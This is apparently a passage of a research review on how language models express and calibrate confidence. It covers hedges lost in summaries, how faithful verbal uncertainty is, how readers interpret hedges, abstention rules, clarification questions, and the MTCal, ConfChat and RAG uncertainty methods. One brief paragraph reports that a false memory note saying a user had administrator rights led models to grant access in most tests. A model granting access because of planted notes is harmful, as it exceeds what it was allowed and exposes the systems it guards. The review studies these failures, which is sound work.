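*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* reports the strongest result in favor of search. The researchers took 300 sentences from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), removed the confidence level that the scientists had attached to each, and asked models to restore it. Search nearly doubled the accuracy of both Gemini 2.5 models and made them overstate certainty less. With the four confidence levels numbered from 0 ("low") to 3 ("very high"), Gemini 2.5 Flash's average overstatement fell from 0.265 to 0.097, and Pro's from 0.066 to 0.030.

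The models could have looked up the confidence levels, since the public IPCC reports print each one in parentheses at the end of its sentence, and no condition in the study blocked access to the reports. The result shows that search can correct a model's estimate of how certain a claim is when web pages state that certainty explicitly, but they rarely do so for the questions people ask search agents.

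Longer reasoning did not make up for a lack of search. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% of the labels right without reasoning, a peak of 45.0% with a short budget of 64 to 192 tokens, and 35.7% with 768. Its overstatement of certainty grew from 6% to 21.3% as the budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens. On a second set, in which models rated the strength of the evidence that a substance causes cancer, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% with reasoning switched on. The paper concludes that more reasoning consistently makes things worse, but accuracy on the climate sentences returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The early gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance, since there were only 300 sentences.

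More reasoning did not help an agent that could search, either. When Xie and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high, its accuracy on answerable questions went from 74.1% to 74.6% and its rate of correct abstention went from 46.6% to 45.4%. The computing cost per correct response nearly tripled.

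## How uncertainty is lost in wording and what readers infer

People who ask a search agent or chatbot a question usually see sentences without a probability. Uncertainty can be lost at three points: when the model rewords a hedged source, when it puts its own uncertainty into words, and when the reader interprets the wording.

### Hedged sources and confident summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They called a conclusion generalized if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things, put the result in the present tense or turned it into a recommendation. One abstract concluded that certain doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide were "superior to placebo in improving glycaemic control through 26 weeks" in a group of young patients.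 Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained generalized conclusions. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
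| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |

These rates overstate the number of serious distortions. A summary counted as generalized even if it only changed "was associated" to "is associated", and many of the generalized summaries still contained words such as "suggests" or "may". Summaries by human experts are a useful comparison because experts also have to simplify. On 100 full medical articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tend to do worse, but the table only partly supports this. GPT-4 Turbo is older than ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek, yet it did worse than both with the simple prompt.

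In a newer study, *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models reword single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then had GPT-5.4 mini judge which version sounded more certain. In one case, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase stated it as the cause. The table shows how often larger models changed the certainty of a sentence.

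| Model | Science as news, more certain | Science as news, less certain | Radiology paraphrase, more certain | Radiology paraphrase, less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

Belem and colleagues describe a general bias toward more certainty. The radiology results fit that, but GPT-5.4 weakened scientific claims twice as often as it strengthened them. Certainty is also hard to judge, and the human annotators often disagreed about it, though the AI judge matched their average view better than a typical annotator did.

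Small changes can add up when a model repeatedly rewords its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Hedges may also disappear when an assistant keeps notes between conversations, and *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) traces their loss in such a system to the step that condenses notes into memory. Hedges that survive may not make models more cautious. A false note that a user had administrator rights generally led models to grant access in 68% to 81% of tests if it used "reportedly", compared with at most 13% if it used "probably", "may" or "might". An open model with 30 billion parameters was an exception, granting access about 81% of the time with every kind of hedge.

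In medicine, losing a hedge can change treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, had GPT-OSS 120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 summarize 1,200 clinical documents for doctors or rewrite them for patients. The models left out about half of the findings. Of the findings they included, they kept the original level of certainty for only 34% to 46% and stated 38% to 45% as definite. The versions for patients, who are least able to check them, were worse than those for doctors. About a third of the labeled phrases were plain negatives such as "no pneumonia", so the figures include findings that were not hedged. Reviewers found errors in 18% of the labels in a sample.

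When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash how certain a phrase was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time, so failure to recognize hedges explains only part of the loss. Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the share of findings with the right level of certainty to between 43% and 63%. In tests by Belem and colleagues, instructions to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty also helped, reducing the share of news rewrites with altered certainty from 64% to 42%. The remaining errors were about equally likely to overstate or understate certainty.

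Peters and Chin-Yee's accuracy prompt had the opposite of its intended effect, possibly because it didn't name a particular feature to preserve. They also recommend setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, to zero, because this cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. But Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made changes in certainty more common. The studies used different models and measures, so setting the temperature to zero is not a dependable remedy.

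None of these experiments on rewording included a search step, but a RAG system also has to reword the passages it retrieves. Those passages may also contain fewer hedges than older writing did. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedge words became 23% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use. AI-assisted writing could explain the fall, but the timing alone does not prove it.

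### Do a model's hedges match its own uncertainty?

When a model answers from its own knowledge, there is no source text whose hedges it could keep. Researchers instead ask whether its wording is faithful, meaning that it sounds as certain as the model's repeated answers are consistent. They measure confidence in each claim by self-consistency, and another language model rates how decisive the wording sounds, from 0 to 1. The score is

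faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose half of a model's sampled replies say that a library opened in 1912 and the rest give other years. "The library opened in 1912" has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. "It's possible that the library opened in 1912" would score close to 1.

To score a dataset, researchers average the scores from ten equal bands of confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because confidence averages 0.5 across the bands. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets and found average scores of 0.36 to 0.54 when the prompt did not mention uncertainty. Simple requests to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even though the researchers picked the best of several prompts for each dataset afterward.

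Those scores depend on how people understand hedges. If a model uses "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, a user could still learn what it means. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this consistency in 13 models. They calculated a model's average confidence for each hedge on one set of questions, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the same hedge in new sentences. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's "perhaps" means in one subject could therefore badly misjudge its confidence in another.

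Gemini 3.1 Pro had prediction errors of only 0.08 and 0.12, but prediction was easy because its hedges all corresponded to nearly the same confidence, which also made the choice of hedge uninformative. For most models, hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan excluded unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B.

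A model's wording can still indicate how likely its answer is to be right. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model answered questions using both retrieved text and its own knowledge. It was right 80% of the time when it used words such as "certainly", 42% with "likely" and 28% with "not sure". But two-thirds of its answers had no hedge or word of certainty, and only 59% of those were right.

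Language models introduce errors when they put numbers into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated forecasts and had them choose among seven phrases from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same forecast, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the probabilities. They were even worse at describing how uncertain each forecast was. Giving the models summary figures, so they had nothing to calculate, did not solve the problem. The scoring penalized models for leaving phrases unused, so their poor results may partly reflect using only some of the phrases.

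### Prompting and tuning for faithful wording

MetaFaith changes only the prompt, so it needs no training or access to the model's internals. One language model writes instructions telling the answering model to reflect on its confidence and choose words to match, and the operator places them before the user's question. In tests on 14 models, the method raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its answers to those of a simpler baseline in 83% of comparisons.

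When Liu and Cohan tried one of these prompts on four models, the relative spread in average confidence between hedges shrank by 29% to 55%. The prompt can therefore make wording match confidence more closely on average while making the choice between "possibly" and "probably" less informative.

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning instead retrains the model on its own answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe five steps:

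1. Sample an answer to a question.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Measure confidence in each claim from the other sampled answers.
4. Choose the matching hedge from a table based on studies of how people read such phrases. For example, "possible" covers confidence from 0.40 to 0.55, "very likely" from 0.80 to 0.90, and "certain" anything higher.
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedges included.

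The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people, films and other subjects. They skipped step 2 because the answers were so short, and trained the model on the hedged versions. The method does not require knowing the correct answers. The table shows faithfulness on other PopQA questions.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked to express uncertainty | Tuned, hedge within the sentence | Tuned, hedge added at the end |
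|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

The gains for OLMo 2 13B carried over to two other question sets, and its accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

The scores are less impressive than they look, because a model could get about 0.75 by calling every answer "possible". That wording has a decisiveness of about 0.5, which differs from confidence by 0.25 on average across the ten bands. Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for wording unrelated to confidence, which is correct for a model that always sounds certain but too low for one that always hedges.

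Their examples show that the tuned model varies its hedges. It calls Woody Allen "very likely" the director of *Anything Else*. Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replies that Bryan Elsley is "unlikely" to have done so. The second reply may be faithful, but a reader who wanted a name learns only that Elsley probably isn't the director. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would express the same doubt and still answer the question.

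### Faithful wording for a wrong belief

Wording that faithfully matches a model's internal confidence can still mislead, because faithfulness does not depend on whether the answer is right. Suppose a retrieved passage says that a library opened in 1921, when it really opened in 1912. Eighteen of 20 sampled replies repeat 1921, so confidence is 0.9, and a tuned model writes that the library "very likely" opened in 1921. If a reader takes "very likely" to mean 0.9, the reply is perfectly faithful. If only 50 of 100 such answers are right, the model is still perfectly faithful but overconfident by 40 percentage points.

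*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) points out that the same can happen when a retrieved passage is merely incomplete. Liu and colleagues found mostly weak to moderate correlations between faithfulness and calibration error across datasets. To get wording that is both faithful and calibrated, a developer would have to correct the model's confidence before choosing the hedge.

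### How readers interpret hedges

Even a well-chosen hedge does not convey an exact probability. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed in its answer. The readers gave lower and upper limits that were 22 to 29 percentage points apart on average, depending on the language. Some bands in the tuning table, such as 0.70 to 0.80 for "quite likely", are only 10 points wide, which is finer than the distinctions readers make. Italian and Hindi speakers inferred more confidence from weak hedges than speakers of most other languages did, while Japanese speakers inferred less from strong wording. The study had at most ten readers per language, so individual habits could account for some of these differences.

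Terranova and colleagues also found that, on multiple-choice questions, models' hedges as readers understood them were worse calibrated than token probabilities or agreement among samples, but better calibrated than the percentages the models stated.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied how models express certainty and how people respond to it in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They prompted three models to include an expression of certainty or doubt in answers to exam questions. Across the languages, 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 39% of Llama 3.1 70B's and 49% of Llama 3.1 8B's. GPT-4o's rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. Even 11% is too high, because annotators labeled wording "strong" only if it conveyed certainty or near certainty.

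GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions were weak ones such as "I think", but the second part of the study suggests that this doesn't protect Japanese readers. Bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and the opening words of an AI's reply, then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, which canceled the benefit of the extra hedging. Because participants never saw the answers, the experiment isolates the effect of wording but leaves out other clues that people use, such as whether an answer sounds plausible.

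Answers with no hedge may be the riskiest. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on plain statements even more than on statements marked as certain. Sadi and colleagues found that three-quarters of the wrong answers in their missing-referent study had no hedge, so readers would have had little reason to doubt them.

### Confidence labels and source indicators

Developers can show confidence outside the text, as a label or percentage under the answer. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users, who wanted such indicators but disagreed about what they meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. The researchers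 then surveyed 1,000 US users, and about 96% said they verify AI answers at least some of the time. They mostly searched online or looked at the sources, and asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common methods.

The researchers then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medication. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label or percentage, source icons, source icons plus confident or cautious wording, or none of these. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62, a very small difference given that the percentages shown were 85% and 30%. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so they barely distinguished between them.

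Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Warren and colleagues report that trust fell furthest when the wrong answer had been marked as high confidence. This may be partly because those people trusted the chatbot more to begin with. Each person saw only one answer, so the experiment can't show whether people learn to use an indicator that proves reliable over weeks.

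### Missing caveats in public chatbots

Most of these experiments used prompts or screenshots that researchers designed, but Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) covers chatbots as the public uses them. The British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no answer on sensitive topics such as asylum support repeated the central false claims in circulation.

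The recurring faults were mostly missing qualifications. Some chatbots presented outdated policies or figures as current. Several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, like the model in the Portland example, which didn't say which city it had assumed. Full Fact did not measure confidence, and 22 questions about British life are too few to estimate how common the fault is elsewhere. But its findings show that an answer can mislead without containing an invented fact. When a rule differs between England and Scotland, naming the country it applies to helps the reader more than adding "probably".

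### What too much hedging costs

Warren and colleagues suggest that indicators may do better to err on the side of caution, because confident errors damage trust. But caution is useful only if it is selective. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedges 30, including 15 of the wrong ones. A reader who checks every hedged answer finds three-quarters of the errors with 30 checks. If the chatbot hedges all 100, the reader has to check everything or ignore the hedges.

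*I Don't Know* (2026) shows how easily a remedy for overconfidence can make a model too cautious. The study tested a RAG system on 30 questions, with an added step that makes the model reflect on its uncertainty. With incomplete passages, the number of confident answers from a GPT model fell from 19 to 6, which was appropriate. With relevant passages it also fell, from 22 to 12, although many of those answers probably needed no hedge. The added step made some replies more cautious but did not change the system's answer in any of 720 runs.

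## Reducing overconfidence without retraining the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change what it reads, for example by delaying the question or removing the model's earlier replies. The developer can also change what the system does with the model's answers. The least demanding method is a rule for withholding answers, which needs only a confidence score. Other methods need many sampled answers, or internal data that the makers of closed models don't share.

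### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p × (1 − t) > (1 − p) × t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when confidence exceeds t.

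With a threshold of t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 0.8 chance of being right therefore gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 0.7 chance loses 0.2. Kalai and colleagues propose including the threshold and penalty in the instructions for language model tests, as is done in some exams for people. They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 0.67. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty gives a model a single threshold. A rule outside the model can instead use a higher t for medical questions than for trivia.

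The rule fails if the confidence is inflated. The model in the earlier example gives 100 answers with 0.8 confidence at each of two turns and gets 78 right at the first and 55 at the second. Since 0.8 is above 0.75, the model gives every answer under this rule. It scores 78 − 22 × 3 = 12 points at turn 1 and 55 − 45 × 3 = −80 at turn 2, where it should have abstained throughout. No other threshold would make it answer at turn 1 and abstain at turn 2, because its confidence is the same at both turns.

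Raw token probabilities can greatly overstate how likely a model is to be right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had to divide GPT-4o's raw scores by 4.1 to make its confidence match its accuracy. On a question with two options, that correction lowers a probability of 99% to 75%, and one of 75% to 57%.

### Leaving the decision to the model

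A developer can also describe the rule in the prompt and let the model apply it. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and it got 63.7% right. When they added an option to abstain and a warning to be careful, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its corrected confidence was about 77%. When the researchers directly raised and lowered the internal confidence signal in Gemma 3 27B, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. Confidence therefore influences whether these models answer.

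However, GPT-4o did not make full use of that confidence. Its corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, so if software had kept the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest confidence, more than 80% of them should have been correct. The effect of an instruction can also depend on the model and the wording. A prompt that stated a threshold worked on GPT-4o but had almost no effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it.

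In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a fuller prompt that asks the model for its confidence, announces payoffs (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining) and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The table shows the share of PopQA questions each model answered, followed by the share of those answers that were wrong. For the confidence cutoff, the researchers kept only each model's most confident answers, matching the number it gave with I-CALM.

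| Model | Plain question | Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | Cutoff on stated confidence | I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% / 53.3% | 29% / 22.0% | 56% / 32.3% | 56% / 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% / 44.4% | 70% / 32.5% | 71% / 33.0% | 71% / 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% / 68.3% | 0.2% / 12.1% | 45% / 57.1% | 45% / 51.5% |

Zong and colleagues measure abstention quality as the share of errors withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. They report that I-CALM improves it by an average of 28.7% over a simple cutoff. Compared with the cutoff, I-CALM scored 8% lower for GPT-5 mini, 16% higher for Gemini and 78% higher for Llama 3 8B, the weakest of the three models. For the two stronger models, the cutoff does about as well.

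Under this scoring, answering is better than abstaining only when confidence is above 0.7. Even with I-CALM, only 64.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, so its answers averaged 0.29 points, less than the 0.4 points for abstaining. All three models would have scored higher by always abstaining.

The models don't seem to calculate with the payoffs. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, the confidence threshold for answering rose to 99.4%, but the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong barely changed (41.8% before, 42.5% after). Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. A right answer still earned only 1, so the model should then have abstained every time, but it still answered some questions. A developer who needs a particular threshold should enforce it in software.

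### When to ask the user

If the user can supply the missing information, asking for it can be better than abstaining. In the Portland example, the model's confidence in the flight time should have been 0.58, because it was unclear which Portland the user meant. With t = 0.75, answering would score 0.58 − 0.42 × 3 = −0.68 points on average. If a clarifying question would give the model a 0.9 chance of answering correctly for either city, the average score would be 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, minus a penalty for the extra turn. Asking is the best choice if that penalty is below 0.6.

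Low confidence doesn't show that asking would help, since a task can be hard even when the request is clear. P(Sufficient) is a better basis for deciding when to ask, but it requires token probabilities. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* presents a method that uses only text. At each step, the agent states its confidence in its next action and, separately, its uncertainty about the request, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

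The study tested the two-number method on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which had a detail removed, such as a product's color or where to put a mug. It scored the agents with F1, which combines the share of their questions that were needed with the share of incomplete tasks on which they asked a question. On the household tasks, the method raised F1 by an average of 73% across five models compared with a single confidence score.

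The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of the requests it asked about were incomplete. On the shopping tasks, those figures were only 11% and 27%, and the second is worse than asking at random would achieve. However, the published rates imply that it asked on only 15 shopping tasks, too few to rule out chance. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 raised the share of incomplete household requests it asked about to 62%, and raising the threshold to 0.75 cut that share to 4%.

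Better questions did not lead to more finished tasks. Across all the tests, including three with no details removed, the success rate averaged 28.6% with the single score and 27.0% with the two numbers, a drop that could be due to chance. GPT-5.1 also remained overconfident in its actions, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66.

Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, tested how well models clarify ambiguous questions with a simulated user who has one particular meaning in mind. The model earns 1 point for finding that meaning, and loses points for the length of its messages and for questions that don't help. The table shows some of the results.

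| Model | Found the meaning | Questions per conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 |
| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.00 | 0.27 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the meaning about equally often, but Llama asked nearly twice as many questions. K2-Think V2's very poor score is mostly due to the length of its messages, since the penalty for each of its questions was about 11 times that for one of Llama's. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than half as much as a reference strategy did from asking questions instead of answering at once.

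Models ask more questions when users reply unclearly. Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 1.07 questions per conversation with cooperative users, 1.98 with vague ones and 2.33 with users who contradicted themselves, while its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. Two prompts meant to improve the questions made little difference. The better one raised Qwen's success rate by only 0.4 percentage points.

A good question also doesn't help if the model can't use the reply. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this as the remaining bottleneck for Llama and Qwen models after fine-tuning taught them to ask.

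### MTCal: correcting confidence at each turn

With an open model, a developer can read the hidden states, lists of numbers that the model computes for each token on the way to predicting the next one. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues use them in MTCal, a method for correcting the inflated confidence they found after persuasive messages. It works in five steps:

1. Ask the model questions with known answers, and challenge each reply for up to five turns or until the model changes its answer.
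2. Mark every answer right or wrong.
3. At each turn, sort the answers into groups by their length-normalized likelihood and calculate each group's accuracy.
4. Average the hidden states from the model's last layer over all the input tokens, and feed the result to a small two-layer network that outputs a confidence.
5. Train this network, while leaving the language model frozen, to bring its output close to the accuracy of the answer's group.

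The training minimizes the average of

(accuracy of the answer's group at that turn − confidence)²

Suppose 100 answers at turn 2 have likelihoods between 0.8 and 0.9, and 55 are right. The network's target for each is 0.55. If 85% of the turn 1 answers in the same range were right, their target is 0.85. The network can thus learn that the same likelihood corresponds to lower accuracy after a challenge.

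The table compares ECE at turn 2 on TriviaQA. Platt scaling fits a curve that converts likelihood to accuracy. "Pooled training" means training the same small network with all turns grouped together.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.264 | 0.334 | 0.155 |
| Platt scaling | 0.264 | 0.289 | 0.100 |
| Self-consistency | 0.281 | 0.255 | 0.362 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.417 | 0.582 | 0.309 |
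| P(True) | 0.325 | 0.383 | 0.274 |
| Pooled training | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.164 |
| MTCal | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.092 |

For Llama, almost all the improvement comes after the challenge, since MTCal reduced ECE at turn 1 only from 0.064 to 0.050. The poor result for pooled training shows that the network has to learn from each turn separately. Zhang and colleagues did not try a separate Platt curve for each turn, which would need only token probabilities and would show how much of the gain requires hidden states.

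MTCal can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. Every answer in a group has the same target, so the training doesn't reward the network for distinguishing between them. The study doesn't report AUROC, which would measure this separation. Llama's Brier score on TriviaQA, which reflects both calibration and separation, improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. With Gemma on SciQ, the model's own stated confidence had a better Brier score than MTCal (0.107 against 0.122), although it was much worse calibrated.

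MTCal also needs labeled conversations. The researchers used 800 questions per dataset for training and another 200 for validation. A network trained on TriviaQA worked nearly as well on the other two datasets, so a developer may not need new labels for every subject. New kinds of users are a harder problem because the researchers challenged right and wrong answers alike. If real users object mainly to wrong ones, accuracy after an objection will be lower than the network predicts.

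In one conversation, the model correctly named Henry IV as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster, and MTCal gave the answer a confidence of 0.65. The confidence rose to 0.69 and then 0.75 as the model kept its answer through two challenges, and fell to 0.44 when the model switched to Henry of Grosmont. The increases are reasonable if answers that survive challenges are more often right. A rule that showed only answers with confidence above 0.6 would have shown the user the right answer and withheld the wrong one.

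### ConfChat: choosing words by confidence

ConfChat, from the same study, uses MTCal's confidence to change the answer itself. For each token, it takes the model's five most probable candidates, runs the model on each and calculates

score = 0.4 × token probability + 0.6 × MTCal confidence

At turn 1, the candidate with the highest score becomes the next token. At later turns, ConfChat also brings back the candidates from turn 1. If a candidate appears in both sets, ConfChat adds its two scores.

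Suppose the user asks for the capital of Australia and each city's name is a single token. At turn 1, Canberra scores 0.76 and Sydney 0.26. The user then suggests Sydney, and the new scores are 0.40 for Canberra and 0.56 for Sydney. Based on the new scores alone, the model would switch to Sydney. Adding the turn-1 scores gives Canberra 1.16 and Sydney 0.82, so the model keeps its answer.

The same arithmetic can also block a correct suggestion. If the model had started with Sydney and the user had suggested Canberra, ConfChat would have kept Sydney, given the same scores with the cities swapped. A new answer wins only if its lead at the later turn is larger than its deficit at turn 1, so ConfChat depends on MTCal to score the better answer higher overall. The study doesn't establish how often this happens, because none of the follow-up messages was designed to supply the right answer, and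 on SciQ the suggested answers were always wrong.

The measured gains are modest. ConfChat raised accuracy at turn 1 by 1.3 percentage points on average. Charts show that accuracy also stayed steadier over later turns than with two other defenses, one that used a prompt to remind the model to be wary of users and one that wrote the model's confidence into the conversation.

ConfChat is also slow because it needs a confidence estimate for each of the five candidates at every token. The researchers limited answers to phrases of one to four words. MTCal would give only a single number for a longer reply with several claims, so readers couldn't tell from it which claim was doubtful.

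### Why uncertainty estimates fail with retrieved passages

Retrieved documents, like objections, can distort confidence. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested seven methods of estimating uncertainty on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, with and without retrieved documents. One method, semantic entropy, samples ten replies, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely probability is spread over the groups. A higher value means more uncertainty.

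On PopQA, irrelevant documents lowered average semantic entropy from 4.86 to 4.37 for Llama 2 and from 5.66 to 3.73 for Mistral, without making answers more accurate. To find out what goes wrong, the researchers set out five conditions, or axioms, that a sound uncertainty estimate should meet. Suppose a model is asked to name Manchester United's stadium. If it answers "Old Trafford" both before and after retrieval and the passage agrees, uncertainty should fall. If it answers "Wembley" both times and the passage contradicts it, uncertainty should rise. The table gives all five conditions with results for semantic entropy in Llama 2.

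| Answer after retrieval | What the passage does | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Supports it | Fall | 3.78 → 3.21 |
| Same | Contradicts it | Rise | 4.16 → 3.55 |
| Changed | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old | Fall | 4.89 → 3.02 |
| Changed | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new | Rise | 4.15 → 3.55 |
| Same | Has nothing to do with it | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

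Semantic entropy fell in all of the first four cases, so it met the two conditions that require a fall but failed the two that require a rise. More surprisingly, the last row shows that uncertainty rose when an irrelevant document left the answer unchanged, although average uncertainty over all answers fell. The overall fall must come from questions where the irrelevant document changed the answer.

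Soudani and colleagues correct an estimate by multiplying it by a factor that depends on the passage:

corrected uncertainty = (1.20 − 0.05 × E − 0.05 × R₁ − 0.90 × R₂) × uncertainty

E measures how closely the answers with and without retrieval agree in meaning. R₁ measures how well the passage supports the answer given without retrieval, and R₂ measures how well it supports the answer given with retrieval. All three range from 0 to 1. MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model, computes R₁ and R₂. When the answer stays the same, the factor is 0.20 if the passage fully supports it and 1.15 if the passage gives no support. The correction therefore depends mostly on whether the passage supports the final answer.

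With this correction, semantic entropy better distinguished Llama 2's right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, from 0.73 to 0.80 on TriviaQA, and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

The method assumes that passages are true and don't contradict one another. If a counterfactual passage fully supports a wrong answer, the correction cuts the uncertainty by up to 80%, even though it should be high. Sufficient-context checks have the same weakness.

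### Predicting whether an answer follows its sources

Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, check retrieval and answering separately. Their first stage filters passages with a form of conformal prediction, which uses past cases to set a cutoff with a known error rate. On questions with known sources, they record the retrieval scores of the correct passages and choose a cutoff that 90% of them exceed. The system then discards any passage that scores below the cutoff.

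The guarantee means that a correct passage has about a 90% chance of passing the filter. The paper also says it guarantees that a passage that passes the filter comes from the right source, which doesn't follow. For example, if a search returns one correct passage and nine wrong ones, and half of the wrong ones pass, only about 17% of the passages that pass are correct (0.9 out of 5.4).

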